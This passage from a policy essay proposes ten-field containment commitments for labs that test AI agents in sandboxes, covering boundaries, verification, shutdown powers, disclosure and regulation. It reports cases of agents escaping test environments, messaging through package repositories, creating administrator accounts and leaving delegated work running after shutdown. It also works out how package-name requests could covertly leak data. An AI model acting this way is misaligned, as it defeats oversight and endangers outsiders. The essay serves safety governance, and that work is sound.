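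Lu recommends placing the sandbox inside an independently enforced outer boundary. If an agent crosses only the inner boundary, evaluators can let the run continue while they watch. They must stop it if the agent threatens the outer boundary, the run reaches an agreed limit, or they can no longer monitor it adequately. If a lab names both boundaries in advance, its on-call staff can tell a test result from an emergency.

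The lab should describe the attacker it assumes, including the most capable model it expects the boundary to hold, the tools and computing budget available to that model, the number of agents that might cooperate, and anything earlier runs may have left behind. For the sandbox itself, it is safest to assume, as Prasakis does, that the agent has full control of everything inside.

For each component the boundary relies on, the lab should record what the maker has promised. If the maker hasn't promised to contain hostile code, the lab should show that the containment goal would still hold if the agents controlled that component.

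A containment commitment should state the evidence that its controls work. Lu wants an independent verifier to check each control. To check a network block, for example, the verifier would attempt a connection and examine a separately collected traffic record that neither the agents nor the control can alter. The verifier would repeat the check whenever a change might affect the control. OpenAI agrees that a single check isn't enough, because several small and apparently unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. A lab that cites clean test runs should also state the escape rate those runs can rule out.

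**The power to stop.** The commitment should give one time limit for halting the agents and another for ending anything they started, which may continue after the test stops. It should also name the people who can order a stop without asking the team that wants the results. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it had to shut down another version it had since found. Lu recommends keeping a protected record of everything an agent has delegated or scheduled, so that staff can cancel it all.

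A lab can leave a test switched off while it repairs a containment failure, so its most useful promise about repair is that the test won't restart until somebody independent of the test team has checked the work. Britain's AISI did something similar after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. AISI resumed most testing about two months later, after meeting them. A repair deadline still makes sense for a product that customers keep using, such as Claude Code. Microsoft's customers need fast repairs for the same reason, since Microsoft can't switch off every Windows computer while it writes an update.

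**Disclosure.** NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes ongoing sharing of safety knowledge from formal reports to a government body. A lab needs deadlines for both, and an earlier deadline for warning anyone its model may have attacked. It should also report near-misses, which the American agencies define as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

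Outsiders can't attack a private test environment, but the lab could build a copy with nothing valuable inside and pay researchers a bounty for escaping from it. Escapes that exploit wrong settings should qualify, since wrong settings caused the failures at Irregular. The lab should also state separately which flaws it will repair and which it will pay for.

The commitment should lapse when the lab wants to test a stronger model, give agents more resources or change an important component. OpenAI already has a rule like this. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra models might have critical hacking ability, then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

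Expiry raises a practical problem because a lab has to test a new model in some environment before it knows how capable the model is. The lab can start with no outside connections and allow them only after seeing the results.

### A hacking test that needs software packages

Suppose a lab wants to measure how well a new model can break into computers, and the model needs to install packages, as the agents did in OpenAI's test. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), cybersecurity experts said that the most capable models may need air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks. The model can still install packages in such an environment if the lab copies them in before the test begins. The lab also has to run the model inside the environment, because a link to a model elsewhere would be another opening.

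The lab might fill in the commitment as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | The lab's entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Inner: each agent's virtual machine. Outer: the edge of the closed group of computers |
| Goal | Inner: no agent can read or change anything on the host or in another agent's machine. Outer: nothing inside can exchange data with a computer outside |
| Assumed attacker | M or a weaker model, without safeguards, in full control of its virtual machine; 100 million tokens per attempt; up to 500 cooperating agents |
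| Dependencies | Hypervisor: its maker intends to repair escapes. Package store: its maker promises no containment, so the outer goal must hold even if agents control the store |
| Evidence | A separate team tries to connect to the outside before every run, and tests the outer boundary with the package store under M's control |
| Power to stop | Any on-call engineer or outside assessor; all agents halted within 5 minutes and all delegated work within 1 hour; a drill every month |
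| Repair | No restart until the separate team has repeated its tests; the maker of a faulty component told within 24 hours |
| Disclosure | People at risk warned within 24 hours of a credible suspicion; the regulator told within 72 hours; a public summary within 30 days |
| Bounty scope | Any escape from a copy of the environment, including one through a wrong setting |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or earlier if the lab changes the model, the limits or a component |

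If OpenAI had filled in the dependencies field honestly, it would have found the main weakness in its design. The connection check would have revealed Irregular's mistake before the first run. This comparison favours the template, because anyone writing one now knows what went wrong in 2026. The next failure may involve something none of the ten fields covers.

AISI could not have used the outer goal in this example because its test needed internet access. Without a list of permitted addresses, AISI would have had to say that it had no outer boundary and was relying on instructions and monitoring.

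A fixed set of packages also makes the test less realistic, because an agent may need one that nobody copied. The lab could let agents request packages by name from a service outside, but each request would then carry a little information out. If an agent can choose among a million names, one request can convey

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits

A hundred requests can carry about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, even if their timing reveals nothing. That is enough for a password but far too little for a model's weights. The lab could still set a goal that an inspector can check, such as "at most 100 requests per run, visible only to the package registry". It would also have to treat every returned package as potentially hostile.

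### Objections

OpenAI's report contains an argument against naming any boundaries. It concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and people may trust anything called a boundary too much. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly presents sandboxing as one of several layers, alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

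A lab can enforce a named boundary with several controls, but it needs the dependencies field to know whether those controls are independent. If two controls each fail in 1% of tests and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of tests, or 1 in 10,000. If both also rely on a shared component that fails in 0.5% of tests and disables them both when it does, the agents get through in about 1 test in 200. That is about fifty times as often, even though both designs have two layers.

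Publishing the commitment could help attackers, including a future model that reads it in its training data. This is a good reason to keep software versions, detailed settings and alarm rules confidential. There is less reason to hide the goal, the time limits or the expiry rule, which give an attacker little help. A lab could publicly describe a dependency as "a package store whose maker promises no containment" and give the product's name only to the assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information from assessors' reports. The assessor would say whether a redaction affects the conclusions, which makes it harder for a lab to hide a bad result by calling it a security secret.

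Labs might declare as little as possible under a default like Microsoft's, which attaches no promise to anything the company hasn't named. The opposite default would suit dangerous tests better, so that a lab could not run a test with the model's safeguards removed unless it had declared an outer boundary. The lab could still set a weak goal for that boundary, so someone else would have to set a minimum, such as preventing unauthorised access to outsiders' computers.

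The risk that paperwork will replace security is harder to dismiss. A lab can complete all ten fields and ignore them, and scoring written policies encourages this. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates countries on their containment guidelines, deployment restrictions and emergency protocols. A country could score well without anyone having tested a sandbox. The best protection is to prefer entries that somebody has to demonstrate. A connection check shows whether a connection gets through, and a shutdown drill shows how many minutes a shutdown takes. The Australian guidance likewise tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures. A lab without enough staff to both write the document and run the drill should run the drill.

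Stopping runs is also expensive. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks after the July intrusion, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. These costs are a reason to decide in advance when to stop. Let q be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent and C the cost of the pause. Stopping is worthwhile if

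q × H > C

If a pause costs $1 million and has a probability q of preventing $50 million in harm, staff should stop whenever q is above 2%. But outsiders would suffer much of that harm, and the law might not make the lab compensate them. A lab that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, or $5 million, would wait until q reached 20%. Between 2% and 20%, continuing would benefit the lab but be bad for everyone else. An engineer facing such an alert at night shouldn't have to settle that conflict, so the rule should be written in advance, and the lab shouldn't write it alone.

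### Who could set the terms

| Who sets the terms | Knowledge | Incentive | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Knows the environment best | Wants safe tests but also fast results, and bears only part of the harm | Can stop a run immediately, but nobody can make it do so |
| Customer | Knows little about internal tests | Wants to protect its own data | Can refuse to buy, if it is large enough to matter |
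| Insurer | Has few past escapes to learn from | Wants to avoid claims it has to pay | Can raise the price or refuse cover |
| Certifier | Knows what the lab lets it see | Wants to keep its reputation, but also its clients | Can withhold approval or publish criticism |
| Regulator | Knows what the law lets it demand | Should protect outsiders, but faces political pressure | Can impose fines or orders, where a law allows them |

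A large customer can influence vendors considerably. FedRAMP is the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. After the July intrusion, its director told vendors that are slow to patch to stay out of government, according to a Nextgov headline that appeared alongside Kelley (2026), *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. But customers mainly care about the products they buy, so few would ask about a test of an unreleased model. The victim of an escape also may not be a customer.

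Insurers would have a stronger reason to ask if they had to pay outsiders' claims. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says that test results increasingly inform insurance underwriting, although a comment from one small organisation is weak evidence of what insurers require. Insurers also have little to base a price on, since labs have disclosed only a handful of serious escapes, and even those would be a poor guide to the risk from a stronger model.

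Certifiers can learn much more if they work inside the lab. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a way to raise serious concerns with the board. This would give assessors much of the knowledge they lack, but no power over a lab that ended a voluntary arrangement, so the authority to stop a run would have to be in the contract or the law.

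Most governments have so far offered advice. The American and Australian guidance is voluntary, and so is the White House's programme for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Britain's AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it hopes to develop practices that could inform formal standards, but isn't seeking to impose requirements. Illinois, however, requires large developers to commission outside audits every year.

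Two recent proposals would give governments a larger role. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have U.S. federal agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Examiners inside the labs would check compliance. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, and the companies that host or deploy models, to secure the systems they control.

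A regulator doesn't need to choose the technology. A rule that required virtual machines would have done little in July, because OpenAI's containers already ran inside them. The regulator could instead require every lab that tests dangerous abilities to state and meet:

- a goal that covers harm to outsiders
- the most capable model, the largest budget and the greatest number of agents that the boundary is meant to hold
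- who can stop a run, and the maximum time it may take
- deadlines for warning possible victims and the government
- the changes that end the commitment
- a check by somebody who doesn't run the test

The lab would choose the mechanisms and show its dependencies and evidence to the assessor in confidence. It could also decide whether to offer a bounty. This division uses the lab's knowledge without letting the lab alone decide how much risk outsiders should bear. The regulator would still need enough technical staff to recognise a goal that sounds strict but doesn't cover the likely escape routes.

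A large developer in California could make a commitment like this binding without a new law by including it in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. Everyone else has reason to ask for the commitment because it would be binding, which also gives the developer a reason to leave it out. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.
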